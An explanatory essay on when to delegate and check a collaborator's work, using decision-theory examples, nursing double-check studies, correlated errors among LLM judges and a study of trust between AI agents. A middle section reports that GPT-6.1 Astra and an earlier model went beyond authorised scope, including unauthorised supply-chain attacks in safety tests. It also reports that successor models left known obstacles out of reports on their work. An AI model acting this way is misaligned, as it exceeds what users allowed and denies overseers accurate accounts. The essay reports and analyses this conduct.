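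Sah and Stiglitz likewise find the conditions that favour polyarchies more plausible than those that count against them. They report that this still holds when people adapt their standards to the information they have. Ana, for example, should be stricter when her approval alone is enough than when Ben must also agree.

A group of three or more can require more than one approval without requiring everyone's. If a third colleague judges as well as Ana and Ben do, requiring two approvals out of three passes 90 per cent of good projects and 22 per cent of bad ones. With equal numbers of good and bad projects, this rule does better than requiring one approval or all three when the loss from a bad project is between about 0.22 and 2 times the gain from a good one.

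Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, study how large a committee should be and how many members must agree, given that each evaluation takes resources. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, finds that pure hierarchies and polyarchies usually don't use the best rule.

### Giving better judges more weight

Counting approvals equally wastes information if some members judge better than others. In 1982, the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out how much each vote should count. They considered a choice between two options where the members make independent mistakes. If both options start out equally likely to be right and both kinds of mistake are equally serious, a member who is right with probability p should get a vote with weight

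log(p / (1 − p))

The group then chooses the option with the larger total. The formula follows from Bayes' rule. If Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, her vote makes her option nine times as likely to be right as the other. The vote of a technician who is right 60 per cent of the time makes an option 1.5 times as likely to be right as the other. When votes are independent, these ratios are multiplied together, which is equivalent to adding their logarithms.

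If two such technicians both disagree with Ana, their votes together favour their option by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, while hers favours the other by 9 to 1. The group should follow her, and will then be right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent under an equal vote. But if Ana were right 80 per cent of the time and each technician 70 per cent, the two technicians should outvote her. An equal vote would then be right 83 per cent of the time, slightly more often than Ana alone.

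The AI teams that Pappu and colleagues tested made the first of these mistakes when they compromised between their expert's view and everyone else's. The opposite mistake, overrating the expert, does less harm in this example. If the group follows Ana because it thinks she is right 90 per cent of the time, but she is really right 65 per cent of the time, it loses only about 2 percentage points compared with an equal vote. A group that ignores an expert who really is right 90 per cent of the time loses 11 points. The loss from overrating would be larger if the supposed expert were worse than the technicians.

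### Do AI agents ask, and do they stay within their authority?

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that too often went beyond what users had authorised. The model could handle complex tasks with little human help, and OpenAI had planned to release it in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Jain also criticised how it told users what work it had done. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe.

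The same model was also less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles.

The swap calculation suggests how these two changes could be connected. If an agent's training rewards it for completing a task but takes nothing away for harm outside the task, the agent counts a bad swap as 0 instead of −1. Accepting at once then seems to be worth 1 point and asking 1 − c, so any delay makes asking look worse. This is only a possible explanation, because OpenAI said it still had to investigate what caused the change.

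The UK's AI Security Institute had already found similar behaviour in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. It ran simulations to see whether models would carry out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the real target relies on. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set.

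Unclear instructions only partly explain these attacks. In some runs, the model continued after the institute had told it that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it reasoned that an action was out of scope but took it anyway because it seemed harmless or nobody had explicitly forbidden it. This defeats the purpose of a limit, which people often set because the collaborator may be wrong about what is harmless.

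The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. The figures therefore don't show how often the model oversteps in ordinary work. They also count completed attacks, so some of the increase may come from greater skill rather than greater willingness. This might help explain why OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall.

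Even a small rate of overstepping matters if a company runs many copies of an agent, because a single copy can cause harm by acting alone. If each of 100 copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of taking a harmful action, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one will take it.

When instructions are unclear, more reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at judging when to ask, as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found.

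OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026. Its advice to developers resembles the calculation about a swap that Ben can cancel. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* reports that OpenAI suggests telling the model to make reasonable assumptions that it can reverse, state them, and keep working. The model should stop and ask if the task changes substantially, if it is stuck, or if the user has to make a decision. It should also check before doing anything destructive or irreversible. To reduce delay, developers can let it ask a question while it continues with work that doesn't depend on the answer. The guidance doesn't show how reliably the model follows these instructions.

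An agent that acts first also has to report what it did. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Both performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

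Ben's plan to accept the swap tonight and cancel it in the morning fails in the same way if he doesn't tell Ana about the swap. She can't object to a swap she hasn't heard of, so a bad one loses the full point instead of the 0.2-point fee. If he leaves the swap out of his report three times in ten, the plan earns 0.78 points on average instead of 0.9.

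## How much checking is worth its cost?

Even if Ben reports everything he did, some of it may be wrong. Ana can look for his mistakes, but that takes time she could spend on something else.

Suppose Ben has analysed a set of samples. If a mistake goes unnoticed, the laboratory loses 50 points. If Ana catches it, they lose only the 10 points it takes to redo the analysis, so she saves 40. She finds 80 per cent of mistakes, and each check takes time worth 2 points. She should check if

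chance of a mistake × 0.8 × (50 − 10) > 2

which means whenever Ben's error rate is above 2/32, or 6.25 per cent. If he errs in 10 per cent of analyses, a check saves 3.2 points on average and takes 2. If he errs in 5 per cent, it saves only 1.6, so Ana should leave his work alone.

False alarms raise the error rate at which checking becomes worthwhile. If Ana also mistakes 5 per cent of Ben's correct analyses for wrong ones, and the laboratory loses 10 points each time he redoes one, she should check only if his error rate is above about 7.7 per cent.

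The threshold applies to each job, so Ana can go wrong by relying on Ben's average error rate. Suppose he errs in 5 per cent of his jobs, but he marks one job in five as doubtful, and 17 per cent of those contain a mistake, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Ana would lose 0.4 points per job if she checked everything, but would gain 3.4 points per doubtful job if she checked only those. If one job is worth checking, so is every other job with the same risk and stakes, so random spot checks, which can deter a shirker, do little here except help her estimate Ben's error rate.

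### Checks that can't change a decision

A check is worth making only if at least one possible result would change what someone does. Ben should run the batch if the chance of contamination is below 33 per cent. A normal control reading puts that chance at 3 per cent, and a high reading puts it at 53 per cent. He could run the control a second time before he decides.

If the first reading was normal and the second is high, the chance of contamination rises to 12 per cent, but he should still run the batch. Repeating a normal reading is therefore worth nothing. If the first reading was high and the second is normal, the chance falls from 53 to 12 per cent, so he should run a batch he would otherwise have postponed. This makes repeating a high reading worth 2.7 points on average, before he subtracts the time it takes.

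Some checks provide evidence, but too little to change a decision. The weaker control reads high for 30 per cent of contaminated batches and 10 per cent of clean ones. It can't help Ben after either reading, because at most it would raise the chance of contamination from 3 per cent to 9 or lower it from 53 per cent to 47, and neither change crosses his threshold of 33 per cent.

A check can also come too late. If Ana finds an error after the journal has printed their results, she can publish a correction, but she can no longer stop readers from seeing the wrong figures. The check is then worth only the harm that the correction prevents, plus whatever she learns for the next analysis.

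### Choosing how hard to check

So far, Ana has chosen only whether to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, let a worker choose both how much work to hand to an AI system and how much effort to put into checking it. The worker's success rate is

(1 − d)w + da + d(1 − a)φ(s)w

Here d is the probability that the worker hands over a job, w is the worker's own success rate, and a is the AI's. The worker puts effort s into checking, on a scale from 0 to 1, and spots an AI mistake with probability φ(s). The first term covers jobs the worker does correctly, the second covers jobs the AI does correctly, and the third covers AI mistakes that the worker spots and corrects.

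The net gain from checking, which Huang and colleagues call the verification surplus, is

(1 − a) × [(b + l)w − C] × φ(s) − V(s)

where b is the worker's benefit from success, l is the loss from failure, C is the effort of doing the job by hand, and V(s) is the effort of checking. This has the same form as Ana's calculation. It multiplies the chance of a mistake by the saving from correcting it and the chance of finding it, then subtracts the cost of the check. It also allows for the worker getting the job wrong the second time. Each extra bit of effort finds fewer new mistakes than the last, so the worker stops where a little more checking would no longer pay for itself.

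In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75 per cent of the time and the AI 65 per cent. A success is worth 14 points more to the worker than a failure. Workers differ in how much effort the job takes them and in how reliably they check, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table shows the results of the example's formulas for two workers, one quick and one slow.

| Effort to do the job by hand | Checking reliability | Worker's best choice | Jobs done correctly |
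|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Just below 0.35 | Do everything by hand | 75% |
| 1 point | Just above 0.35 | Hand everything over and check carefully | 74% |
| 2.5 points | Below 0.18 | Hand everything over without checking | 65% |
| 2.5 points | 1 | Hand everything over and check carefully | 80% |

If the quick worker hands over a job without checking it, she saves 1 point of effort but loses 1.4 through the AI's lower success rate. Handing it over makes sense only if checking adds at least 0.4 points. Checking adds that much once her reliability passes about 0.35, and she then switches from doing every job herself to handing over every job and checking at about 75 per cent of full effort.

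She switches all at once because her gain or loss is proportional to the share of jobs she hands over. If handing over one job is worthwhile, so is handing over all of them. She cannot begin with light checks either, because they would not make up the 0.4 points.

The slow worker saves 2.5 points by handing over a job and loses 1.4, so he hands it over even if he can't check it well. When his reliability passes 0.18, he starts to check, but only a little at first. Huang and colleagues show that this change can also be abrupt if a little checking is nearly useless, as when someone has to read a whole report before noticing anything wrong with it.

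A poor checker can also switch directly from doing the work to handing it over unchecked. This happens when doing the job by hand takes more than 1.4 points of effort, and the success rate drops from 75 to 65 per cent. These switches become more gradual if partial delegation is easier for the worker than complete delegation.

Such switches can hurt an employer who cares more about failures, and less about the worker's effort, than the worker does. A better AI can therefore make the employer worse off. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 per cent. A quick worker with a checking reliability of 0.1, who would have done the job by hand, now gives it to the AI and doesn't check the result, so the success rate of the job falls from 75 to 70 per cent.

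Huang and colleagues point out that this harm disappears if the worker and the institution agree on how much success, failure and effort matter. The worker can always refuse to use the AI, so having it available can't make the outcome worse by their shared standard. The worker still switches abruptly, but at the switching point the two options are equally good for everyone. This applies to Ana and Ben if they share goals strictly.

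They can still lose points if Ben misjudges the AI. Suppose he works quickly but checks poorly, and he believes the AI is right 70 per cent of the time when the true figure is 65. He hands over the job unchecked and loses 0.4 points each time, although he wants exactly what Ana wants. A similar loss can occur if he doesn't have enough time either to do the work himself or to check it properly.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using one clinician's diagnoses of 38 cases. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible conditions in 17 cases. With the AI's help, the clinician matched them in 15 and worked about a third faster. The AI alone matched them in 14. Fitting the model to these results gives an estimate that the clinician caught only 9 per cent of the AI's mistakes. With so few cases, the drop from 17 to 15 could easily be chance, and Huang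 and colleagues don't claim that it confirms their model.

### Tasks that need more or less checking

The 6.25 per cent threshold changes with the task. Besides verifiability, Tomašev and colleagues list several other features that matter. Criticality is how serious the consequences of failure are. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which is easy for a draft email and hard for one already sent. Subjectivity is how far success depends on preference, as in logo design.

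| Ben's task | What changes | Ana should arrange a check if his error rate is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | Nothing | 6.25% |
| Critical: a hospital will use the result | An uncaught mistake loses 210 points | 1.25% |
| Reversible: they can correct the result next week | An uncaught mistake loses 20 points | 25% |
| Hard to verify: the checker has to repeat most of the work | A check takes 16 points | 50% |
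| Subjective: a technician judges whether Ana will like a chart | The check finds only 20% of mistakes | 25% |

These features can have opposite effects on how much checking is worthwhile. If the result is both critical and hard to verify, the threshold is 10 per cent, so Ana should accept a check that would take too much work for an ordinary analysis. For the chart, she would do better to look at an early draft herself, since only she knows what she likes. Tomašev and colleagues similarly recommend repeated feedback from the person whose preferences define success.

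Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task that is hard to verify until someone can check each part. Ana may be unable to judge Ben's conclusion that a new coating resists heat, but she can check his temperature records and his arithmetic. Checking the parts catches only the mistakes within them, and Ben could measure and calculate everything correctly but still have tested the wrong property.

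Some tasks are so small and predictable that arranging a check would take more effort than the task is worth. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval may start approving them automatically.

Suppose Ben completes 40 jobs a day. Ten have a 20 per cent chance of containing a mistake and thirty have a 7 per cent chance, so every job is above the threshold for checking. If Ana always finds 80 per cent of mistakes, she gains 51 points a day by checking every job, or 44 by checking only the ten riskiest. But if checking all 40 tires her so much that she finds only 40 per cent, she loses 14 points a day. She should then check only the ten riskiest, even though each of the 40 checks seemed worthwhile by itself.

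Tomašev and colleagues propose a framework but report no experiments showing how well it works. The arithmetic does support their general point that one fixed level of checking can't suit every task.

### What a second checker adds

Ana might also ask a technician to check the work again. Suppose the result is critical, so that catching a mistake saves 200 points, and Ben errs in 10 per cent of analyses. Of every 100 mistakes, Ana finds 80 and misses 20. The technician also finds 80 of every 100 when she checks alone, but her value as a second checker depends on how many she finds of the 20 that Ana misses.

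| Mistakes the technician finds among the 20 Ana missed | Points saved per analysis | Net of the 2 points a check takes |
|---|---|---|
| 16, if her mistakes are independent of Ana's | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| 8, if they tend to miss the same things | 1.6 | −0.4 |
| None, if they always miss the same things | 0 | −2 |

Two checkers have correlated errors if they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A less accurate checker can be more useful if her errors are different. Someone who finds only 60 per cent of all mistakes, independently of Ana, would find 12 of the 20 and save 2.4 points. Rules that require two approvals also depend on the approvers making different errors.

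With the original stakes, where catching a mistake saves 40 points, a second check would save at most 0.64 points and still use 2 points. The first checker has already found most of the mistakes, so a second check is worthwhile only when the stakes are higher.

Ana's check is also less useful if she and Ben tend to make the same mistakes. If she taught him a faulty method, she may find 80 per cent of most people's mistakes but a much smaller share of his. Similarly, if a bad reagent made the first control reading high, a second reading with the same reagent will probably be high too, and Ben won't gain the 2.7 points he expected from repeating the control.

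### Two nurses and one dose

Hospitals often require two nurses to confirm the patient, drug and dose before giving high-risk medication. Both nurses want the patient to get the right treatment, so they are checking for mistakes, much as Ana and Ben are.

*Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison in which nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with a single check and 2.12 with a double check. That is 29 per cent fewer errors, but the hospital needed about 1,160 double checks to prevent each one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm the average error does, and the original researchers doubted that the effect was large enough to matter clinically.

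Later evidence hasn't settled the question. A systematic review, summarised in *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units*, found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* cites a review by Koyama and colleagues as showing that double-checking, as nurses carry it out, is not effective. The more cautious conclusion seems better to me, because most of the studies didn't define an independent double check or record how often nurses actually did one.

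Small numbers are another problem. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check drugs that two nurses had previously checked. Staff reported four errors in seven months, compared with five in the same months of the previous year. That is too few errors to show that the two methods are equally safe, and staff may not have noticed or reported every error.

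Nurses also often skip the check or do it only partly. In a simulation reported in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, staff completed a median of one of the seven steps in a double check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30 per cent completed any other step. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists reasons including interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse. Some nurses also see little risk, or little need for the check.

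A completed form may still record a weak check. A nurse can catch a colleague's error by calculating the dose alone, but if she is first asked "this is 5 milligrams, isn't it?", she already has an answer in mind and may simply agree with it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* calls this a "primed" check, as opposed to an independent one. Two people can also be less careful than one if each relies on the other to notice a mistake.

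The hospital studies are therefore better evidence about double-checking as busy staff practise it than about two independent checks. To get an independent check, Ana should give the technician the raw data and let her calculate a result before she sees Ben's.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

Researchers now often use several language models to judge or answer the same question. This takes much less time than asking several people, but it adds little if the models make the same mistakes. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

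n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, ten judges count as ten. If r is 1, they count as one. For any value in between, the result can never exceed 1/r, however many judges join the panel.

In *SynthAVE*, r was 0.36 across a panel of 21 judges, so the panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. By the formula, two judges from the same family are worth 1.3 independent votes, and two from different families are worth 1.5. Choosing the second judge from a different family therefore helps, but that judge still adds only about half an independent vote.

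Other panels gave similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1 per cent); if their mistakes had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent votes, so even their unanimous agreement was only as strong as that of three or four independent judges. It also found that changing the model family, prompt style or random training seed did not remove the shared errors.

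A panel can still be useful, as in *SynthAVE*, where it did better than any of its members. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model gave the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote sometimes missed it because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. Adding more votes would not have solved this problem, though a user would have to know in advance which model was best in order to beat the vote.

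Different models also tend to make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the same formula, the three forecasts are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research and may not be directly comparable. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction.

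Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Newer models might differ, but if the pattern holds, a second model will become less useful as a checker as models improve, because the first will make fewer mistakes and the second will be more likely to share them.

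If an AI system has analysed Ana's data, she should therefore be wary of relying on another system's opinion that the analysis looks right. She can learn more from a check that brings in new evidence, such as running the calculation on samples whose true values she knows. The paper on Colombian law likewise recommends better individual models, or answers tied to reliable sources, over consensus.

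### How checking affects the person checked

Checking can also change how often Ben makes mistakes. With the original stakes and an error rate of 10 per cent, the laboratory loses an average of 5 points per analysis if nobody checks, and 3.8 points, including Ana's time, if she does. But if Ben becomes less careful because he expects her to catch his mistakes, and his error rate rises above 16.7 per cent, they would be better off without the check. If he takes more care because she will read his work, they gain more than the 1.2 points she expected.

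People may also resent being controlled. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* with a game about money. In one version, a player called the agent had 120 units and could transfer any number of them to another player, the principal, who received two units for each one transferred. The principal could first require a transfer of at least 10. Some agents gave less under this requirement than they would have given freely, and overall the principals lost more from this reaction than they gained from the minimum.

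Suppose one agent would freely give 20 units but gives only 10 if the principal imposes the minimum. The principal then loses 20 units by imposing it. If the agent is selfish and would otherwise give nothing, the principal gains 20 units. In a group of only these two types, the principal therefore gains on average from imposing the minimum if more than half the agents are selfish.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. *The Hidden Costs of Control: An Unsuccessful Replication Study* (Ploner and Ziegelmeyer, 2007) again found that control had hidden costs but did not fully reproduce the original result. *Hidden costs of control* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the experiment four times with 476 people. It largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but they were usually too small to cancel the benefit of control.

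The players in these games did not share goals, because every unit the agent gave away left him with less. If both had wanted the highest total, the agent would have given all 120 units, and a minimum of 10 would have made no difference. The minimum also couldn't reveal a mistake or improve anyone's work. The experiments suggest that some people react badly to control itself, and Ben might too if he took Ana's checks as a sign of distrust. But the experiments don't show how large this reaction would be between collaborators who want the same result.

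Orzach and Quist (2024) argue in *Managerial Intervention, Employee Motivation, and Collaboration* that intervention can motivate people. Their example is Apple under Steve Jobs, who once asked for 50 versions of a cardboard box before he approved one. Apple's designers often said his interventions motivated them. He could find flaws they had missed, and he cared about good design as much as they did, so they could expect their effort to lead to a good product.

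In Orzach and Quist's model, an employee works to find an idea and a manager then works to learn how good it is. Suppose the employee gains 10 points from 70 per cent of ideas and loses 10 from the rest. If they carry out every idea, finding one is worth 4 points to the employee on average. If the manager spots and rejects half the bad ideas, finding one is worth 5.5 points, so the employee has more reason to look. But if the manager misses the bad ideas and rejects half the good ones to save money, finding one is worth only 0.5 points.

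If the employee and manager value every idea identically, the model implies that the employee works harder the more effort the manager puts into evaluating ideas, because someone will find the flaws before they do harm. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, it doesn't matter in this case who makes the final decision.

A manager's standards for one employee can also encourage another to work harder. An earlier paper, *Empowerment in Teams* (Orzach and Quist, 2022), considers two employees whose efforts depend on each other. Apple's engineers had more reason to work hard on a design if they knew that Jobs would accept only good work from the designers, and the designers benefited from the engineers' effort.

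The account of Apple comes mostly from published descriptions of Jobs, and neither model is supported by an experiment. The models also leave out pride and resentment, which may have caused the reaction in Falk and Kosfeld's game. Still, the models are closer to Ana's situation than the game is, because her checks can improve the result Ben wants. She is most likely to motivate him if she looks for mistakes he can't easily see and tells him what she finds. If she only repeats checks he has already done well, she uses her time and gives him little reason to welcome them.

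## How should checking change with a partner's record, and does it?

Ana can apply the 6.25 per cent threshold only if she knows Ben's error rate. She doesn't know it when he first joins the laboratory, so she has to estimate it from his work and revise the estimate after each job.

### Learning from a record

Suppose Ana starts by treating every error rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, and always finds out in the end whether Ben's work was right. By Bayes' rule, after n jobs with f failures, she should put the chance of a mistake in his next job at

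(f + 1) / (n + 2)

The formula adds two imaginary jobs to Ben's record, one right and one wrong. Ana therefore estimates a 50 per cent chance of error before his first job, 33 per cent after one clean job and 8 per cent after ten. She should keep checking until her estimate falls below 6.25 per cent, or 1/16.

| Failures so far | Jobs before Ana stops checking | Her estimate at that point |
|---|---|---|
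| 0 | 15 | 5.9% |
| 1 | 31 | 6.1% |
| 2 | 47 | 6.1% |

Each failure keeps Ana checking for another 16 jobs. How long she checks also depends on the stakes. If a hospital will use the result, the error-rate threshold is 1.25 per cent and she needs 79 clean jobs before she stops. If they can correct the result next week, the threshold is 25 per cent and three clean jobs are enough. She can stop checking one kind of job once Ben's error rate on it is low enough, even if she doesn't trust him completely.

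A starting estimate of a 50 per cent chance of a mistake is too pessimistic for a trained colleague. If Ana's experience with other technicians leads her to expect mistakes in about 10 per cent of jobs, she might treat Ben as if he had already done eight jobs without a mistake. She would then stop checking after seven clean jobs instead of 15. This shortcut is less reliable the less Ben resembles the other technicians.

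### What the formula leaves out

If Ana learns of Ben's mistakes only through her own checks, which catch 80 per cent of them, some jobs that look clean will contain mistakes she missed. She needs 19 clean-looking jobs before her estimate falls below the threshold.

Even then, she may do better to keep checking for a while, because she stops learning about Ben when she stops checking. Checking the twentieth job would lose her about 0.1 points on average. But she would have a 5 per cent chance of finding a mistake, and finding one would raise her estimate of his error rate to 11 per cent and make each later check worth about 1.6 points. If Ben has at least two more jobs of this kind after this one, that chance is worth more than the 0.1 points.

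If Ana stops altogether, she also won't notice if Ben gets worse, so she should keep making occasional spot checks.

A partner's record may also be a poor guide to a different task. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gives an example that combines changes of task and skill with the loss of information. A partner does a small job in field X, then a job in field Y, then a large job in field X. In each field, the partner has a 70 per cent chance of being good at the work. It succeeds 90 per cent of the time if it is good at the work and 30 per cent of the time otherwise.

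For each job, an agent can either delegate and see whether the partner succeeds, or give up points to use a backup that always completes the job but reveals nothing about the partner. After the first job, there is a 40 per cent chance that a software update resets the partner's skill in X, leaving it equally likely to be good or bad. On the last job, a failure loses 12 points and using the backup loses 3.5.

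| First job in X | Chance that the partner is good at X, before the update | After the update | Average loss from delegating the last job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner succeeds | 87.5% | 72.5% | 3.18 |
| Partner fails | 25% | 35% | 5.88 |
| Agent uses the backup | 70% | 62% | 3.94 |

The agent should therefore delegate the last job only if the partner succeeded at the first. The possible update makes the old result less informative but not useless. The result in Y makes no difference, because skill in one field is unrelated to skill in the other.

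Delegating the first job instead of using the backup saves 0.91 points, of which 0.68 comes from the job itself and 0.23 from what the agent learns for the last job.

### Building a record on purpose

Colleagues can speed up this learning, as Ben Kuhn, a manager at Anthropic, describes in an essay he adapted from an internal document. In his example, Bob tries to build an "Alice simulator", a mental model of his boss Alice that lets him set priorities as she would without asking her each time. But his simulator may not be good yet, or Alice may not have verified that it is.

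Kuhn concludes that trust comes from "common knowledge of shared mental models". Bob has to predict Alice correctly, and Alice has to know that he can, or she will keep checking. Bob also has to know that she knows, or he will keep asking.

Kuhn thinks it is often reasonable not to trust a colleague yet. He didn't fully trust two of his managers to plan their teams' work about a week after they joined, though they were doing well two months later. He had no evidence of how other colleagues would deal with a team member who was performing badly, because he had never seen them do it.

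Kuhn recommends giving people trial tasks and watching these more closely than usual. Closer watching makes the record more reliable. Under the formula, Ana would need 15 clean jobs instead of 19 if she caught every mistake during a trial. Kuhn also recommends giving feedback even on minor points and sharing one's reasoning widely. His main example is Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gives hour-long talks about strategy roughly every two weeks so that staff can predict what he would think.

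Explanations and feedback can teach collaborators more than a list of successes and failures. If Ben tells Ana why he postponed a batch, she may discover a misunderstanding that hasn't yet caused a mistake. Some officers in Shattuck and Woods's study were right by accident, and a record of results would count them as successes.

The person who wants more trust can help too. Kuhn advises reporting progress often and admitting early when something is going badly. If Ana knows that Ben will ask for help when he needs it, she risks less when she gives him a job he hasn't done before.

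Kuhn says that trust let about 25 people at Anthropic debug an urgent problem in largely independent groups. By contrast, he once saw engineers build something they thought was unnecessary, because getting permission to skip it would have taken longer.

This is one practitioner's experience, without measurements or a comparison group. Kuhn also says that people naturally trust each other more the longer they work together, but the officers who had served longer under their commanders were not clearly better at matching the commanders' intent. Familiarity may therefore increase trust faster than it increases accuracy. Trial tasks avoid this problem because they test the work directly.

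### Six models in an escape room

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested whether language models check a partner less as its record improves. Four agents play a series of games in which they must enter a four-part password to escape from a room. Each part is the answer to a simple arithmetic puzzle, and each agent knows only its own puzzle. It can see who has answered the other puzzles, but not their answers.

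In each round, an agent can do nothing, volunteer a password, or pay one coin to see another puzzle and solve it. A correct password frees every surviving agent, while a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, the game eliminates one agent at random. Each agent starts with four coins, and its score is the number of coins it has left if it escapes, or zero if it doesn't.

Three of the agents ran the same model. The fourth followed a script, so Chen could decide when its answer would be wrong. The others were not told about its mistakes and could infer them only when another agent solved the same puzzle differently or a volunteer died.

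Some models check a lot no matter who their partner is, so Chen compared each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasoned normally within a game but remembered nothing from earlier ones. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

| Model | No memory | Partner always right | Partner wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | 2.11 |
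| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | 2.19 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | 1.18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | 2.76 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | 2.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | 5.17 |

The first four models checked about 60 to 85 per cent less than their memoryless versions when their partner was always right. GPT-5.4-mini checked about 40 per cent less, though Chen's paper is inconsistent about whether this drop is statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash's checking hardly changed. All six models now have successors.

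A large drop in checking roughly matches the simple formula. A volunteer with four coins loses at most four by relying on a wrong answer and spends one to check, so checking helps its own score only if the partner errs more than a quarter of the time. By the formula, an agent should stop checking after three correct games, and Chen found that checking of a reliable partner did fall within a few games.

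These figures cover checks on every teammate, including the copies of the same model, so they measure trust in the whole team, not only in the scripted partner.

### Whom the models checked after a failure

When the partner made a mistake in the first game, most of the models reduced their checks less than they otherwise would have. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as its memoryless version, while GPT-5.1 and Opus still checked less than theirs. Sonnet checked the same amount as it did with a perfect partner.

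GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro directed more of their checks at the partner that had failed. That partner's puzzle received 7 per cent of GPT-5.1's checks without memory and 48 per cent after the early mistake. Gemini's share rose from 3 to 28 per cent. For Opus and Sonnet, the share stayed near 25 per cent, which is what checking the four puzzles equally would give.

If Ana learns that Ben made a mistake, she should usually check his work more, but not the technician's. Checking everyone makes sense if she can't tell whose work was wrong, or if the mistake might have a shared cause, such as a bad reagent. The agents in Chen's game sometimes couldn't tell whose work was wrong, because a volunteer's death showed only that some part of the password was wrong.

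Two failures close together had a stronger effect than two further apart. The table shows the share of checks that Opus and Sonnet aimed at the scripted partner, averaged over the games in which the partner was right. The last column shows what the simple formula gives for the same games, assuming the agents knew about every mistake.

| Partner's mistakes | Opus | Sonnet | Average error rate by the formula |
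|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| Games 1 and 2 | 53% | 57% | 42% |
| Games 1 and 5 | 37% | 24% | 39% |

The formula gives a slightly higher average for mistakes in games 1 and 2, because the second mistake comes earlier and so affects more games. From game 6 onwards, its estimates are identical for both patterns. That difference is too small to explain why Sonnet's share was more than twice as high when the mistakes came together. If agents expected the partner's skill to change over time, they should give more weight to the mistake in game 5, because it was more recent.

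Chen suggests that the cause is the written summary each model carries from game to game. Two mistakes in a row may lead the model to summarise the partner as unreliable, while separate mistakes are less likely to form a pattern. Clustering changed whom these two models checked, but the total number of checks stayed almost the same, at about 2.2 per game for Opus and 2.1 for Sonnet.

The effect of an earlier good record also differed between models. In some series, the partner began with three correct games and then made two mistakes. By the end of these series, Opus aimed fewer of its checks at the partner than when the mistakes had come at the start, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro aimed more of theirs at the partner.

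### When nobody commits

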